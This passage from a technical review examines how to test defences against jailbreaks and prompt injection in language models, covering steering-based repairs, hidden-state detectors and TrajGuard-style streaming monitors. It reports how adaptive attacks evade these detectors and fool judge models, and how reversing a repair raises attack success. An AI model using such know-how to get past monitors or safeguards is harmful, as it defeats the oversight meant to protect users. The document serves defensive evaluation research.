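A hard threshold, a search loop or random noise in a repair can make a gradient-based attack miss its weaknesses, as they can in a purifier. Testers can use the same remedies, BPDA and averaging gradients over random runs. They can also check a gradient by making a small change to the hidden state that enters the repair, with any noise held fixed, and comparing the measured change in the output with the change predicted from the gradient.

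**Does a larger budget help the attacker?** For text, the budget could be the number of search steps, attempts or added tokens. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) explains that an attack is probably flawed if its success rate falls as its budget grows. Sabre, an image defence, failed a similar check because its accuracy was higher after 100 attack steps than after one. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) broke Sabre by fixing one line of its code. In the CounterSteer test, the automated attacker's success rate rose from 14.7% with its starting texts to 17.5% after six rounds of rewriting. Russinovich did not measure longer attacks, which may succeed more often.

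An attack tested against the repair should do much better against the undefended model. If it doesn't, the attack may be weak, or the model's own training may be responsible for the refusals. This doubt applies to the attack that had CounterSteer's exact vector. On the undefended model, its optimised texts did no better than plain injected instructions, with 22 successes in 52 cases compared with 26. The search had optimised the texts for the defended model, so this doesn't directly measure its strength, but its 2 successes in 52 against the defended model could still reflect a poor search. Russinovich similarly treats another group of failed gradient attacks as a limit of the attack and not as proof of robustness.

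A tester can also reverse the repair. Adding CounterSteer's direction instead of subtracting it raised the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 13.5% to 55.8%. Random directions of matched size did not raise it in any of the controls, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the increase.

An attacker who knows about the repair should do at least as well as one who doesn't. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) tests a repair for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text. An attack through the image succeeded on 79% of 100 examples without the repair and 12% with it. Three versions of the attack that took the repair into account succeeded on 14%, 6% and 12%. The repair may be hard to evade, but the version that succeeded on 6% did worse than the uninformed attack, so at least one of the informed searches went badly.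 A test with a larger budget would help distinguish a strong repair from weak searches.

### Counting retries and harmless requests

Russinovich's figures also show why testing each request with a single attempt is not enough. Attacks that tried to change a detail of an action the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded on 30.3% of attempts. When the attacker tried 24 wordings in each of 18 cases, at least one worked in 13 of them. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded in all 18, so the risk varies a great deal between cases, as it does between images. Attacks that tried to make the agent take a completely new action worked on only 0.7% of attempts, but still succeeded at least once in 3 of 18 cases.

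Results on harmless tasks can reverse the ranking of defences. The table shows this for gpt-oss-20b on a standard set of agent tasks. The last column compares how many harmless tasks the model completed with and without the defence.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks still completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 100% |
| Filter that removes tools | 0.0% | 10.9% |
| Text classifier (DeBERTa) | 3.4% | 47.2% |
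| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 90.6% |

CounterSteer would rank last of the three defences if they were judged only on their results against attacks. Russinovich therefore rejects any setting where the defended model fails to act more often than the undefended one. Jailbreak defences need a similar rule for refusals, and the test should include some harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### What changes when the input is text

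Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so an image attacker can follow a gradient in small steps. A prompt changes one whole token at a time, and the gradient only roughly indicates which replacement might help. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that people still find stronger attacks on language models than automated methods do. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the defences and tasks, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants together succeeded every time. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier, and a convincing test also needs skilled human attackers who know how the repair works.

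There is also no agreed budget, or limit on how much an attacker may change the input. An image budget ensures that the picture keeps its true label, but Rando and colleagues point out that this reason for a budget doesn't apply to jailbreaks, because a harmful answer is a failure whatever the prompt was. It is also unclear which prompts should count as attacks. A user who asks a model to repeat a harmful text gets harmful output, but the request reveals no new weakness. Researchers could set an artificial limit, such as a prefix of fixed length, which would make defences easier to compare, but real attackers would not have to obey it.

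A tester could instead let the attacker edit the hidden state directly, within a fixed distance, just before the repair. This restores smooth gradients and a clear limit on the attack, but it also allows states that no prompt produces. Surviving a well-run test of this kind would be strong evidence that the repair works, at least within that distance, but a repair that failed might still resist attackers who can only write text.

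Scoring is harder too, because it usually depends on a judge model instead of a true label. Rando and colleagues describe three problems with such judges:

- They are less reliable than people.
- An attack can fool the judge as well as the model.
- If the defence includes a filter that resembles the judge, the two will tend to miss the same harmful answers, and the defence will look better than it is.

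Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason. Tests on agents can avoid the problem by checking what the agent did, but the results still depend on how success is defined. In Russinovich's test, the attacker succeeded in 13 of 18 cases if any tampering with the targeted detail counts, but in only 1 if the attacker's text has to be copied exactly.

### Repairs that wait for a detector

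Many repairs, including NeuroArmor and the one in JBShield, act only when a detector flags the hidden states. CounterSteer has no detector to evade, but its fixed strength lets some mildly worded attacks through.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, compared five detectors under attacks adapted to each one. At each layer of the model, their own detector, MTK, ranks known harmless and harmful prompts by how close their hidden states are to the new prompt's, and records how high the nearest harmless ones rank. It flags the new prompt if its sequence of ranks across layers is unusual. The other four detectors use hidden states or gradients in simpler ways.

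The study estimates how often an attack both works and escapes detection as

undetected success = attack success × (1 − detection rate)

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, with each detector set to flag about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. The "before" figures come from a separate test with attacks that were not adapted to the detectors. The "before" figure for undetected success is the share of attacks the detector missed, which is the highest value it could have.

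| Detector | Detected before | Detected after | Undetected success before | Undetected success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | at most 17% | 78% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | at most 27% | 62% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | at most 29% | 50% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | at most 62% | 48% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | at most 5% | 17% |

On Vicuna-7B, the four older detectors caught none of the adapted attacks, and undetected success averaged 88%. MTK caught 85% and reduced undetected success to 13%. The formula for undetected success treats success and detection as independent. If the attacks that work are also the hardest to detect, the true rates of undetected success are higher.

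These results show that, for the older detectors, a high detection rate on ordinary attacks is a poor guide to the rate on adapted ones. MTK's advantage is less certain. Its ranks change in jumps, so they have no useful gradient, like the rounding purifier in the earlier example. Zhang and colleagues present this as a strength, but it also makes the detector hard to test. They attacked it with three smooth substitutes they designed, and the best attack succeeded undetected 19% of the time. A better substitute might succeed much more often, and they acknowledge that stronger attacks could defeat the method. The samples may also have been small, since all nine detection rates for the attack they consider strongest are multiples of 1/21 after rounding, which would fit about 21 attacks per setting.

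A repair that depends on a detector will alter the harmless prompts that the detector flags by mistake. MTK flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but its reference collection included 200 prompts from the same benchmark. A false-alarm rate of 5% on ordinary prompts is high for a widely used service. When Zhang and colleagues allowed a false-alarm rate of only 1%, MTK caught 74% of ordinary GCG attacks, and at 0.1% it caught 19%.

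Derya and Sunar, citing Bailey and colleagues (2024), note that a model can produce harmful output while monitors of its hidden states detect nothing unusual.

### Monitoring while the model writes

*TrajGuard*, the April 2026 detector that follows hidden states as the model writes, averages its risk score over the last eight tokens and over eight layers, so that one odd token does not trigger it. If the score stays above a threshold for three steps in a row, TrajGuard pauses the answer and uses a language model, by default the protected model itself, to check whether the text so far is harmful. If it is, TrajGuard ends the answer; otherwise, it resets the score and the model continues.

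TrajGuard was tested against 12 kinds of jailbreak on four open-weight models. It cut the average attack success rate from 52–75% to 2–10%. The paper's headline figure of 95% is the share of attacks that failed with TrajGuard in place, but about 35% failed without it, so the defence stopped about 92% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The scoring somewhat favoured TrajGuard, because an attack counted as successful only if GPT-4o gave the answer the top harmfulness score of 5.

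TrajGuard affected harmless users only slightly. On XSTest, which contains safe questions that sound dangerous, the false-positive rate rose by 1.5 points from 37.0%, and text generation slowed by 5.2 milliseconds per token. Without the second opinion, TrajGuard raised false positives by 18.4 points.

For most attacks, TrajGuard interrupted the answer after about 18 to 33 tokens. For DeepInception, which hides the request in nested fiction, it took about 86 on average. A service that displays answers as the model writes them would already have shown that text to the user. Testers therefore need to examine what the model wrote before the interruption as well as whether it was interrupted. They also need to let answers finish. Russinovich points out that an automatic check cannot distinguish a refusal from a harmful action that a length limit cut short, so tests with such a limit can understate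 the attack success rate.

TrajGuard leaves open how to defend against attackers who have full knowledge of its monitor. A test against such attackers would have to cover the monitor and the judge together. The protected model also serves as the judge, so a prompt that misleads it in one role may mislead it in the other, and a wrong verdict resets the accumulated risk score.

### Who will run these tests

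Outside researchers exposed most of the weak image defences. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks broke more than 50 defences presented at leading conferences. The paper argues that language model defences are unlikely to get the same scrutiny, because the models are expensive to run and current attacks are inefficient. It also notes that public rankings of image defences excluded methods with random or non-differentiable parts because they were hard to evaluate. That rule would exclude MTK and any repair that uses a randomised diffusion model.

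More of the work therefore falls to the designers. Nasr and colleagues advise them to try to break their own defence by hand and to release it in a form that others can easily attack. When a full test exceeds their budget, designers can at least say so. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of combined jailbreak defences, reports only results from attackers who knew the defence they faced, and identifies the one defence for which its budget did not allow an adapted attack.
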